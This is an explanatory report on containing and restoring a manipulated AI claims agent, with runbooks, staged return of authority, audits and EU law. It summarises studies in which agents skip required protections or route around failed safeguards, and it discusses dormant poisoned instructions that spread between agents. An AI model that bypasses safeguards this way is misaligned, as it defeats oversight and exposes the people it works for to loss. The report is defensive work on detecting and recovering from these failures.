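The October practices suit developers better than companies like the insurer. CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA, said they were particularly for unreleased, highly capable agents "with reduced safeguards". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they draw partly on the experience of NIST's own centre in running secure tests of such models. The TechRadar opinion piece that criticised the treatment of prompt injection also objects more broadly that the guidance leaves victims exposed.

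The objection is partly right. The practices do call for developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But they give a company that receives such a notice little guidance on cleaning up its own systems. A company that rents its model also can't verify the model's weights and has to rely on the vendor.

The insurer can still apply most of practice 7 because it controls the agent's instructions, tools, memory, payment check and logs. The National Law Review also describes the practices as applicable to organisations that deploy agents. The insurer can use practice 7 as a checklist if it also clears outside material from the agent's memory and asks the vendor in writing which model version is running. NIST's planned guidance on incidents with autonomous agents, described by MeriTalk, may eventually cover what practice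 7 leaves out.

### Agents that work around a failed safeguard

Even a clean agent can be unsafe if one of its safeguards fails after the restart, which is fairly likely while staff are still rebuilding services. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to such failures. Each task required a protective step before a sensitive one: backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or getting its access validated before querying a database. The researchers made some tools fail temporarily without changing the agent's instructions, and checked the actual files, uploads and queries instead of the agent's report.

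The first experiment used seven models, 12 tasks and three conditions, for a total of 756 runs. The table covers the runs that ended normally.

| Condition | Runs | Sensitive step taken without protection | Protection dropped after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | Not applicable |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Faults in the protective step | 249 | 49.4% | 16.5% |

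In 39 of the 50 runs where an agent dropped the protection after a fault, it still completed the task, so someone who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong. The difference between random and targeted faults partly reflects how often the agents encountered them, so it somewhat exaggerates the effect of targeting.

For some models, the highest risk was skipping a required protection from the start, before any fault occurred. A third of the runs without any fault lacked a required protection. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but it had skipped the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs. Five of the seven model series date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer models, but an organisation can run the same test on its own agent.

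A second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, tested whether clearer information would help. Agents dropped the protection about equally often whether the failed tool reported a failure (43 of 143 runs), an incomplete result (44 of 143) or an unknown one (48 of 142). Signed evidence that the protection was missing reduced DeepSeek Flash's lapses from 6 in 36 runs to none, but did not help GPT-4o mini. In 68 runs, agents went ahead even though a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing. DeepSeek V4 Pro lapsed more often as failures were repeated, in 7 of 36 runs with one failure and 20 of 36 with three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

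The claims agent's safeguard is to look up the garage's account in the register. If the register is down, a restored agent might take the account number from the invoice and pay, and the payment would look like any other. Telling the agent to wait would not reliably prevent this, so the payment check has to reject any payment without a fresh match with the register.

### Keeping the safeguard attached to the action

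Ma and colleagues' defence, ARGUS, attaches each requirement to the action that needs it rather than to a particular tool or sequence of steps. The requirement therefore still applies if the agent reaches the sensitive action by another route.

ARGUS has three parts. The first keeps a list of requirements that the agent can't edit and records which ones trustworthy evidence currently satisfies. The evidence applies only to a specific object. A scan of one version of a file doesn't count for a later version, and an approval for one destination doesn't count for another. If O is the set of requirements for an action, the outstanding ones are

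U = {o ∈ O : no valid evidence for o in the current state}.

The second part tries out the agent's alternative plan on copies of the files and records. It would accept a plan that copies a file before changing it, but reject one that changes the file first, because the original would be gone before it was copied. The third part repeats the check immediately before each real action and allows the action only if U is empty.

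The researchers compared three set-ups in 864 runs: no defence, a check that only blocked, and a check that also told the agent which legitimate alternatives it had. All 97 cases of lost protection occurred without a defence. Neither check allowed any in its share of the 576 scheduled runs, as expected of a correctly built check that the agent can't avoid.

The two versions differed in how much work the agents finished. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash finished 28 of 36 with blocking alone and all 35 with guidance. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly everything with blocking alone, and Qwen Plus gained less from guidance. Agents carried out only 21 fully verified plans in the experiment, so the gains came mostly from the guidance. Such guidance is easy to add. For example, when the insurer's check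 blocks a payment because the register is down, its error message should include an instruction to put the invoice in the queue for human processing.

ARGUS also had to handle permissions that change after a plan has passed the check. In 448 scripted cases, including payments, a version that read permissions only at the start refused none of the 112 actions whose authority was out of date, while a version that looked up current permissions before each action refused them all. This matters after a manipulation because an agent may return with a plan or approval from before the containment. No language model chose the steps in these cases, and ARGUS protects only the tools that pass through it.

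### Reconnecting agents to one another

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) considers a harder case, in which many agents carry a hidden instruction that stays dormant until a later message activates it. Researchers have demonstrated the separate steps of such an attack, but Matsuoka found no public record of the whole sequence. The paper contains no experiments of its own, and its recovery advice is best read as a careful but untested plan.

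The plan starts with rebuilding every part of the agent's state from a protected source and preventing restored agents from synchronising with ones that may still be corrupt. Staff then replace the credentials, check the rules of the program that approves tool calls, and run canary tests, small trials meant to expose a fault before it can do much harm. They return network and messaging access last, in increments, because it lets a leftover instruction spread from the agent to others. Matsuoka also wants at least one backup kept out of the agents' reach.

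A simple model shows why operators should restore links between agents one at a time. Suppose each corrupt agent in two separate groups passes the false information on to an average of 0.6 others in its own group. The spread dies out because each corrupt agent produces fewer than one successor. If the groups are connected and each corrupt agent also corrupts 0.5 agents in the other group, the total is 1.1, and the spread can sustain itself. In Matsuoka's example, isolation and memory limits reduce the corresponding number from 1.092, with the groups connected, to 0.381. These figures are invented and describe the early stage of a spread, but they show that two groups can each pass every test separately and still be unsafe when connected.

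Tests for dormant instructions also have to cover the moments when old state can return, which Matsuoka lists as restarts, the shortening of an agent's memory, restored backups and contact with other agents. The tests should record what the outside checks blocked and whether the system recovered, since the agent's own refusals are unreliable if its model or memory may be corrupt. Staff should also confirm that each protection is switched on. Matsuoka cites a study in which a sandbox completely stopped an agent worm, but none of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read had the sandbox enabled.

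### A return schedule for the claims agent

The insurer could return the claims agent's authority as follows. Day 1 is the day of the incident, and each date is the earliest possible.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Most it may pay in any hour (euros) | Needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined, from day 1 | Nothing; two employees pay from the register | 0 | Clean rebuild; working monitors and stop switch; payment check refuses the six recorded payments and new forgeries |
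| Drafts, from day 2 | Read claims and draft payments, without keeping a memory | 0 | 29 clean replays of the incident; 100 drafts in a row with the right account |
| Trial, from day 5 | Pay accounts in the register | 3,000 | No payment goes out while staff switch the register off; staff stop the agent within five minutes in a drill |
| Wider, from day 10 | Also write to memory, but not account numbers; send emails from templates | 12,000 | Clean results after a restart, a restored backup and a supervised exchange with the second agent |
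| Normal, from day 15 | Also write its own emails and share its memory with the second agent | 30,000 | Regular review |

The security lead confirms that the agent has passed the tests, and the head of claims approves each step and records the approval in the audit trail. Software may move the agent back a stage at any time but may never move it forward, which SafeHarness allows.

The 100 correct drafts are weaker evidence than they appear. An agent that gets 3 percent of its drafts wrong has about a 5 percent chance of getting all 100 right, and at 16 payments an hour, that error rate would mean about one wrong payment every two hours. The drafts also can't rule out an attacker who waits until the agent can pay again. The trial stage therefore needs its own cap.

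The cap limits the damage if the register itself contains a false account. If staff stop the agent within an hour, the insurer can lose at most 3,000 euros during the trial stage. If they take two and a half hours, as they did on the day of the incident, the agent could reach the cap three times and lose 9,000 euros, the amount it originally sent to the false account. The insurer should therefore shorten its detection time before it raises the cap.

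There is little reason to hurry through the drafts stage. An employee who checks 16 drafts an hour spends 32 minutes of each hour on them. At 40 euros an hour, the checking costs about 170 euros for an eight-hour day. Almost nine days of checking cost as much as one false payment. For an agent that handles thousands of small payments an hour, the same calculation would favour a shorter drafts stage and more automatic checks.

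Even in the last stage, the claims agent doesn't regain all its former authority. Before the incident, it could pay any account in its memory. Now it may pay only accounts in the register, and its payments have an hourly limit. The head of claims also has to accept by name the residual risk that someone may deceive the employees who maintain the register, in which case the agent would pay the wrong account even if every check worked.

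## Writing, rehearsing and auditing the recovery steps

The insurer's staff must take many steps to return the claims agent to work, and several do harm if taken in the wrong order, for example if staff clean the agent's memory before copying it. Few people would get all the steps and their order right on the day of an attack, so an organisation should make as many of the decisions as it can beforehand and write them into a runbook.

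### What a runbook fixes in advance

Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into service. The plan should cover what to do with the system during the search for the cause of a failure, which can take weeks. Brennen, who works for the technology investor In-Q-Tel, also says an organisation's policy should cover who decides during an incident, who is accountable, and when to watch an attacker instead of intervening. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tasks that need runbooks, including finding the affected sessions, quarantining poisoned documents, deleting unsafe memories and notifying users.

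For each job, the runbook has to be specific enough that a tired employee can follow it and an auditor can later check it. The trigger should be something anyone on duty can observe, such as "two payments to an account outside the register" rather than "the agent seems compromised". The permitted action needs limits, so that a person sent to repair the agent's memory doesn't also change its permissions. The runbook assigns each step an owner, who carries it out, and an approver, who allows it. Both should be roles with deputies, because a named person may be on holiday.

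Each step should have a time limit, after which staff treat it as failed. Its approval should also expire, or someone could reuse it weeks later in a different situation. The owner needs a test to check whether the step worked and a way to reverse it if it didn't. Each step should also cite the policy rule it satisfies, so that an auditor can look for rules that no step covers and staff can see which rule they would break by skipping a step.

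When the organisation adopts the runbook, it can approve steps that only narrow the agent's authority, under the one-way rule described earlier, so nobody has to wait for an approver during an attack. Steps that widen the agent's authority or delete anything need a fresh approval.

### CoSAI's division of roles

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, offers a starting point in its incident response framework, dated 27 October 2025. The framework includes an example of how to divide the work, in which the "responsible" role does a task and the "accountable" role has the final say.

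| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Technical investigation | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| External communications | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
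| Post-mortem report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

CoSAI expects organisations to adapt this table, and the insurer would need to. Consulting lawyers before taking a model offline costs money because the agent keeps running in the meantime, so the insurer should consult them when it writes the runbook. The engineer and the commander also write the post-mortem, which means judging their own decisions. That is acceptable for learning lessons, but somebody else must carry out an audit. The table has no row for returning the agent to service, although CoSAI elsewhere asks for leadership approval at key stages of recovery. The insurer would add a row that matches its return schedule.

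CoSAI also divides duties between companies. Providers, such as model developers and the firms that host models, are responsible for the model's robustness and the security of the machines it runs on. Their customers control prompts and context, filter inputs and outputs in their own applications, and detect incidents, so under this division the insurer was responsible for finding the forged invoice.

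The containment measures depend on how the system is built. For a plain language model, CoSAI suggests stricter input checks, content filters and less random output. It suggests resetting the memory and isolating sessions for a model with memory, quarantining the data source for a model that retrieves documents, and disabling tools and tightening authorisation for an agent. The claims agent has both tools and a memory. Disabling the payment tool is the right first step, but resetting the memory would discard 12 valid entries along with the false one. CoSAI also advises taking forensic copies before containment, but the insurer should suspend payments first.

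### Playbooks that software can read

CoSAI recommends writing the runbooks in CACAO, a format that software can execute. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, which the standards body OASIS approved in November 2023, defines a playbook as a set of linked steps. A step can specify its owner, a timeout, the targets it acts on, the next step after success, the next step after failure, and the "agent" that executes it, which in CACAO means any person or program. Steps can branch, repeat, run in parallel or start another playbook. A command may be an instruction to a person, so an organisation can use the format without automating anything.

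The format also lets only a playbook's creator issue a new version or revoke it, and revocation is permanent. Anyone else who changes it must publish the result as a new playbook. A digital signature lets staff verify that nobody has altered the steps since the creator signed them. An attacker who altered the steps undetected could get responders to act on the attacker's behalf.

OASIS expects most playbooks shared in this format to need changes before another organisation can use them, because systems differ. OASIS also leaves the definition of a successful step to each implementation. A program might count a deletion as successful because the memory system returned no error, even though the entry is still there. Whoever writes the runbook therefore has to write the test for whether a step succeeded.

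CoSAI's six sample playbooks show how easily authors leave such things out. The memory injection playbook isolates the session, sends a memory snapshot to the response team for analysis, and then deletes or relabels the bad records. It names no owner or approver, sets no time limits, and ends without checking that the deletion worked. It also uses a step type called "decision", which isn't on CACAO's closed list, so software that enforces the specification should reject the file. The playbook is a reasonable outline for discussion, but it isn't ready to connect to a live system.

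### One step from the insurer's runbook

The insurer's step for repairing the claims agent's memory might look like this. The last column shows where each item would go in a CACAO playbook.

| Item | Step 7: replace the claims agent's memory | In CACAO |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff have found a false entry and saved a snapshot; payments and the second agent are suspended | A condition before the step |
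| Permitted action | Load the last clean backup into an isolated copy, add later entries that match an original document, and switch the agent to this memory; change no instructions or permissions | Commands and targets |
| Owner | Platform engineer on duty, with a claims employee to check entries | Owner |
| Approver | Security lead; the approval expires after four hours | No field; a manual step before this one |
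| Time limit | Two hours | Timeout of 7,200,000 milliseconds |
| Test | The new memory differs from the backup only by the checked entries, and a search for the false account finds nothing | A separate step |
| Way back | An empty memory, with payments still suspended; never the 11:30 snapshot | Next step after failure |
| Policy | Data rule 4: nothing stored since the last clean backup returns to an agent without a check against an original | External reference |

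Two hours is enough for 12 entries at five minutes each, but 30 entries would take two and a half hours, so the step would fail. The insurer would then have an agent that has no memory and can't pay anyone, which is inconvenient but safe. A failed step must never leave the agent with more authority than it had before, because outsiders can sometimes cause the failure. Ma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses up the request quota that a protective service shares with other applications.

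The ban on returning to the snapshot may be the most important entry in the table. When a repair goes wrong, people want to undo their last change, but the earlier state may contain the fault.

### Knight Capital's rollback

That happened at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, though the cause was a software failure, not manipulation. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new code on its order router in the last days of July 2012. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

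The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. After a change in 2005, it could no longer detect when an order had been filled. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over 460 million dollars.

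Knight's technical staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the fault spread to them. The SEC does not say how much of the loss came from this step.

The staff had reversed the latest change to the software but not the change to the orders it was receiving. A rollback is therefore safe only if someone has tested it with current inputs. The insurer should likewise test any restored version of the claims agent with current invoices, including the forged one, before relying on it.

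Disconnecting the router first would have given the staff time to think. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for employees to follow in such an incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If the losses had built up evenly, a rule to disconnect after five unexplained minutes would have limited them to about 50 million dollars. Someone would also have had to be watching for the rule's trigger. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

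### AIR and agents that repair themselves

Software could follow a runbook much faster than Knight's staff could investigate. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) goes further and has the agent respond to its own incidents. A person writes each rule in three parts: a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident in ordinary language, and a remedy that describes the repair. One rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. If a copy of a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder, the agent has to delete it and look for others.

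After each use of the tool, the agent examines its surroundings and decides whether the check applies. If so, it carries out the remedy with its own tools and abandons the original task. It then writes a "guardrail" rule, which it uses in later tasks to block plans that could cause the same incident.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with three agents running GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one controlled a simulated household robot, and one used a web browser. The researchers took the tasks from existing collections of risky tasks and based the rules on those collections' risk categories. People judged whether each incident and repair was real. The table shows totals across categories.

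| Agent | Tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Recurrence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 repairable | 535 |
| Household robot | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Web browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The perfect repair rate for code covers only about a fifth of the incidents, because the researchers classed the other 445 as irreversible. In some of these, for example, the agent had already posted a file online. For one type of programming error, the paper lists more prevented recurrences (25) than detected incidents (19), which is odd because AIR writes a guardrail only after it detects an incident. The introduction puts repair success above 95 percent in every domain, but the household results come to 94 percent.

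AIR raised no false alarms in 50 harmless household tasks and 35 harmless browser tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of the 35. This is a small sample. If AIR wrongly reported an incident in 3.5 percent of harmless tasks, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms in 85 tasks.

The check took 7 to 12 seconds on average, the repair 10 to 26 seconds, and writing the guardrail 36 to 94 seconds. On harmless tasks, AIR slowed the household agent by 44 percent and the browser agent by 40 percent. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a simple filter first, so the agent runs the slow check less often.

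The researchers knew of no earlier incident response framework for agents to compare AIR with, but they removed parts of AIR to see what each contributed. Without a written remedy, the agent had to devise its own repair. The success rate fell from 92.3 to 81.0 percent for the household agent and from 97.7 to 76.6 percent for the browser agent, and repairs took about 30 percent longer. This is good evidence for writing the steps in advance, whoever carries them out.

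The guardrails also reduced repeat incidents. Over three rounds, incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 in 100 coding tasks, from 67 to 5 to 2 in 100 household tasks, and from 8 to 1 to 0 in 50 browser tasks. But each round used the same tasks, so the drop is weak evidence of how the guardrails would perform on new ones. The false-alarm tests counted only wrongly reported incidents, so it is also unclear how many harmless plans the guardrails would block.

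GPT-5 could also write the rules, but the results were somewhat worse, with detection ranging from 85 to 96 percent across the three agents. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but no other metal object. Others required impossible actions, such as restoring a deleted file. A person should review model-written rules before an agent uses them.

### Who should carry out the repair

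A deceived agent is badly placed to judge whether it has been deceived. Suppose the insurer had given the claims agent an AIR rule to check, after every payment, whether the money had gone to an account that didn't belong to the garage. The agent would have looked in its memory, found the false account on file and reported no incident. Even if it had noticed a conflict, it might have concluded that the real account was the wrong one, deleted it, and written a guardrail against paying it.

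Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning, and suggest that it pass cases to a person when its confidence is low. But a successful manipulation may leave the agent very confident. In their tests, AIR detected 23 of 25 incidents that involved deception through phishing pages, phishing emails or text meant to induce risky actions. In those cases the agent could examine the suspicious material, whereas the claims agent had only its own note.

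The main argument for automation is speed. At the insurer's rate of loss, AIR's slowest average check and repair would together cost less than 40 euros, while ten minutes of human deliberation would cost 600 euros. People also make mistakes under pressure, as they did when they removed the code from Knight's seven servers. The insurer can get most of this speed without letting the agent repair itself, because a fixed program can suspend payments in seconds without diagnosing what went wrong.

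A separate agent could handle the slower investigation. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on ten compromised cloud servers. Each agent received a read-only copy of the server's disk and the alerts from a security product, and had to write intrusion reports and a repair plan. Three language models graded the work against 280 checkpoints. The servers had suffered ordinary intrusions, so the test didn't cover repairing a manipulated agent's memory.

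The best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4 percent across detection and planning. No model found and fixed everything on any server. Every model scored lower on planning than on detection, and the gap for GPT-5.5 was 34.7 percentage points. The agents usually proposed the obvious first fix and left out the rest, which is especially dangerous because an incomplete repair looks finished. They were also worse at finding what the attacker had left behind to regain access (58.8 percent on average) than at identifying the intrusion itself (75.4 percent). Newer models may have narrowed these gaps.

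These results support dividing the insurer's recovery work among fixed programs, an agent and employees. A fixed program cuts permissions as soon as a trigger fires. A separate agent without access to live systems drafts the repair from copies of the evidence, and an employee checks the draft against the runbook and the original documents. A program without a language model then runs the exact commands the approver accepted, using the separate recovery account. Matsuoka adds that retention rules should prevent agents from making backups expire in bulk, since an attacker may target the recovery system itself.

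An agent can reasonably repair its own small, reversible mistakes when the check relies on something outside the agent. If the claims agent creates the same draft twice and the claims database shows the duplicate, the agent can delete one. Repeated duplicates should still go to a person, since they may be the first sign of a more serious problem.

### Drills and what they measure

A runbook that nobody has tried will usually contain at least one step that fails. If each of 12 steps works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the sequence works only 28 percent of the time. At 0.99 per step, it works 89 percent. Practising the steps separately is therefore worthwhile, but only a full rehearsal shows whether they work together.

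CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a scenario, and technical drills, in which they perform the steps and time them. Tabletop exercises can take little time. In-Q-Tel's is a 60-minute role play, with scenarios such as a biased deepfake detector in an international crisis. A discussion can show that two people each expected the other to call the bank, but staff will discover an expired login only if they perform the steps.

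The best-known exercises on AI incidents so far were discussions. CISA held its first in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, the four-hour exercise simulated an incident involving an AI-enabled system, and participants worked through how they would share information and cooperate. Participants told reporters that such an attack needs a different playbook from a typical hack (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). A second exercise tested a draft of CISA's AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

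CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the aims of both exercises and the plan to include their lessons in the playbook. It gives no response times or error rates, so readers cannot tell from it whether the second group responded better than the first. Organisations that want evidence of their own readiness will have to measure it themselves.

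The insurer could plant a new forged invoice in an isolated copy of the claims agent connected to a simulated payment service. The duty staff would know a drill was coming that month but not when. An observer would record when they noticed, when they suspended payments, whether they found the second agent's copy, and which steps they did from memory instead of the runbook. If they stopped the payments in four minutes but missed the copy, the next drill should concentrate on tracing.

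Drills can cause incidents. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with test data. On Monday morning, one trading desk was still using that data to generate prices, and the firm lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. The insurer's drill therefore needs a final step in which someone other than the organiser confirms that no forged invoice or test account has reached the live systems.

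Drills should include real incidents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends turning each incident into a regression test, which staff repeat after every change to check that an old fault hasn't returned. The insurer would test its agent against the forged invoice and several variants whenever someone updates the agent's model, instructions or tools.

### What an audit compares

An audit asks whether staff did what the approvers allowed, and whether it worked. The auditor should not have taken part in the response. Let A be the set of approved steps and E the set of steps that staff actually executed. The auditor looks at

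- E \ A, steps that someone executed without approval;
- A \ E, approved steps that nobody executed;
- A ∩ E, steps in both sets, where the time, target or result may still differ from the approval.

The auditor should take E from the logs of the systems that staff changed, because the responders' notes may omit whatever they overlooked. A deviation isn't necessarily a fault. An engineer who cancelled a harmful payment job without waiting for approval may have been right, but the record should include the reason and the name of whoever reviewed the decision afterwards.

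The approver and the executor must be different people, and the software should enforce this by refusing an approval from the account that will carry out the step. If each misses one error in ten and they judge independently, together they miss one in a hundred, but an approver who just trusts the executor adds almost nothing. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation at Knight could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident.

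The auditor also restores a random sample of backups in an isolated environment and checks that each file matches its recorded fingerprint, that the agent runs, and that a few memory entries match their originals. If a tenth of the backups were unusable, a sample of five would include none of them 59 percent of the time, so the auditor needs a larger sample.

An audit can easily end up checking only whether safeguards exist. Knight had reviewed its controls before the failure, but the SEC (2013) explained when it announced a $12 million penalty that the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight's employees disagreed about whether some of its written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to identify them. After the failed drill of 2011, Knight had added an item about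 test data to a checklist without asking more broadly how it would stop wrong orders. The insurer would repeat this mistake if it responded to the forged invoice only by blocking one account number.

### Hash chains

All these comparisons depend on records that nobody has quietly changed. A hash chain makes changes visible. A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

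hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁),

where rᵢ is the text of record i, the sign ‖ joins two texts, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. If someone alters record 20 in a chain of 60, its hash changes and no longer matches the one that record 21 relies on. The auditor recomputes the chain from the start and finds the break.

The hash chain has three gaps. It can't reveal an omission, because the chain stays intact when an engineer performs a step without recording it. It can't detect a false entry, because the hashes match whether or not the entry is true. And someone who can write to the whole log can change record 20 and hide the change by recomputing all 41 hashes from there to the end in a fraction of a second.

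If the insurer sends the latest hash from its recovery log to its external auditor every 15 minutes, nobody can rewrite records from before the last message without producing a hash that differs from the auditor's. The auditor needs independent evidence to detect omissions and false entries. For example, a login by the recovery account with no matching record suggests an unrecorded step, and the bank's list of payments shows whether an agent recorded as suspended actually stopped making payments.

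The log should hold no more sensitive data than the audit needs. The insurer can store documents separately and put only their hashes in the chain. Someone could work out a short text, such as an account number, by hashing every possibility, so the insurer should add a secret random value to short texts before hashing them.

### A record from the insurer's audit trail

This is how the memory repair might appear in the log, with the hashes shortened:

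| Field | Record 47 |
|---|---|
| Recorded | Day 1, 15:38 |
| Runbook | Manipulated agent, step 7, version of 3 March |
| Approval | Security lead, 14:10, valid until 18:10 |
| Execution | Platform engineer, 14:15 to 15:35, through the recovery account |
| Action | Loaded the 08:00 backup; added 12 entries, each with a document number; left out 1 |
| Test | Passed: 12 differences from the backup, false account not found |
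| Deviation | Engineer confirmed the second agent's suspension at 14:20, after starting; its log shows no activity from 14:10 |
| Residual risk | Copies may exist in systems nobody has searched; accepted by the head of claims until day 15 |
| Previous hash | 8c41…e07b |
| Hash | 1fd9…52aa |

The auditor can check almost every line against another source. Someone other than the engineer approved the step before it was executed, and it finished within its two hours. The recovery account's log should show the same times, and loading the saved memory should reproduce the 12 differences. The deviation did no harm, but it shows that the engineer could start before meeting the runbook's condition. In the next version, the software should block the step until the second agent is suspended.

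The line on residual risk has an end date so that someone has to review it. In their survey of agents that change themselves, Chen and colleagues argue that users, operators and auditors should be able to challenge a recovery and reopen it. If a garage reports a missing payment on day 12, the insurer should reopen step 7. Following record 47, staff should begin with the systems that nobody searched the first time.

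## What law requires during containment and recovery

Each step in the insurer's runbook cites the policy rule it satisfies, and some of those rules implement legal duties. In the EU, these duties come mainly from four laws. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The NIS2 Directive sets security duties for sectors such as energy, transport and health. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data. The most relevant US rules concern reporting.

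### What binds in December 2026

| Rule | Whom it concerns | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19, 20 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | Has applied since 2 August 2026, but to few systems if any |
| DORA | Most financial firms, including insurers | Has applied since January 2025 |
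| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Binds through national laws |
| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data | Has applied since 2018 |
| US critical infrastructure reporting (CIRCIA) | Companies in 16 sectors | No duty to report yet |
| US securities disclosure | Publicly traded companies | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | Took effect in January 2026 |
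| Guides from NIST, CISA, CoSAI and others | Anyone who chooses to follow them | Voluntary |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed the sections of the AI Act that classify systems as high-risk and set most of the duties for them. Those sections were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't plan on a further delay.

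The omnibus did not postpone Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents. But under the omnibus, the Act covers high-risk systems put on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 73 therefore seems to be in force but to apply to almost nothing until December 2027. Providers can still report incidents as a precaution.

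The claims agent would remain outside the high-risk rules even then, because Annex III's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and the agent pays for car repairs. An agent that priced health policies would be high-risk. If the insurer built such an agent around a rented model and put it into service under its own name, the insurer would have the duties of both the provider (who develops the system) and the deployer (who uses it).

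Voluntary guides can have legal consequences. The National Law Review expects the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, although the document setting out those practices states that it is not legal guidance. A contract can also make a voluntary practice binding.

### Duties for high-risk systems from December 2027

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. If stopping an agent leaves claims marked as paid when no money has gone out, it has arguably not halted in a safe state. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

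Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the system to record events automatically. The provider (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. For most systems, the Act describes what the logs should make possible, such as monitoring and identifying risks, but doesn't list what they must contain. A log could therefore satisfy an auditor and still omit the memory entries that the scaffolding inserted into the model's input.

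Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The insurer's own financial loss would not trigger these duties, but a manipulated pricing agent that overcharged people with a certain illness probably would.

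The article refers to suspending the system, which is hard to reconcile with authorization-scoped containment. A pricing agent that can no longer set prices but still advises the staff who do is arguably still in use. On a cautious reading, the deployer must stop using the agent for the high-risk purpose altogether and may keep only functions unrelated to that purpose.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform deployers. If the system presents a risk of the kind described above, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

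A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if a complete one follows.

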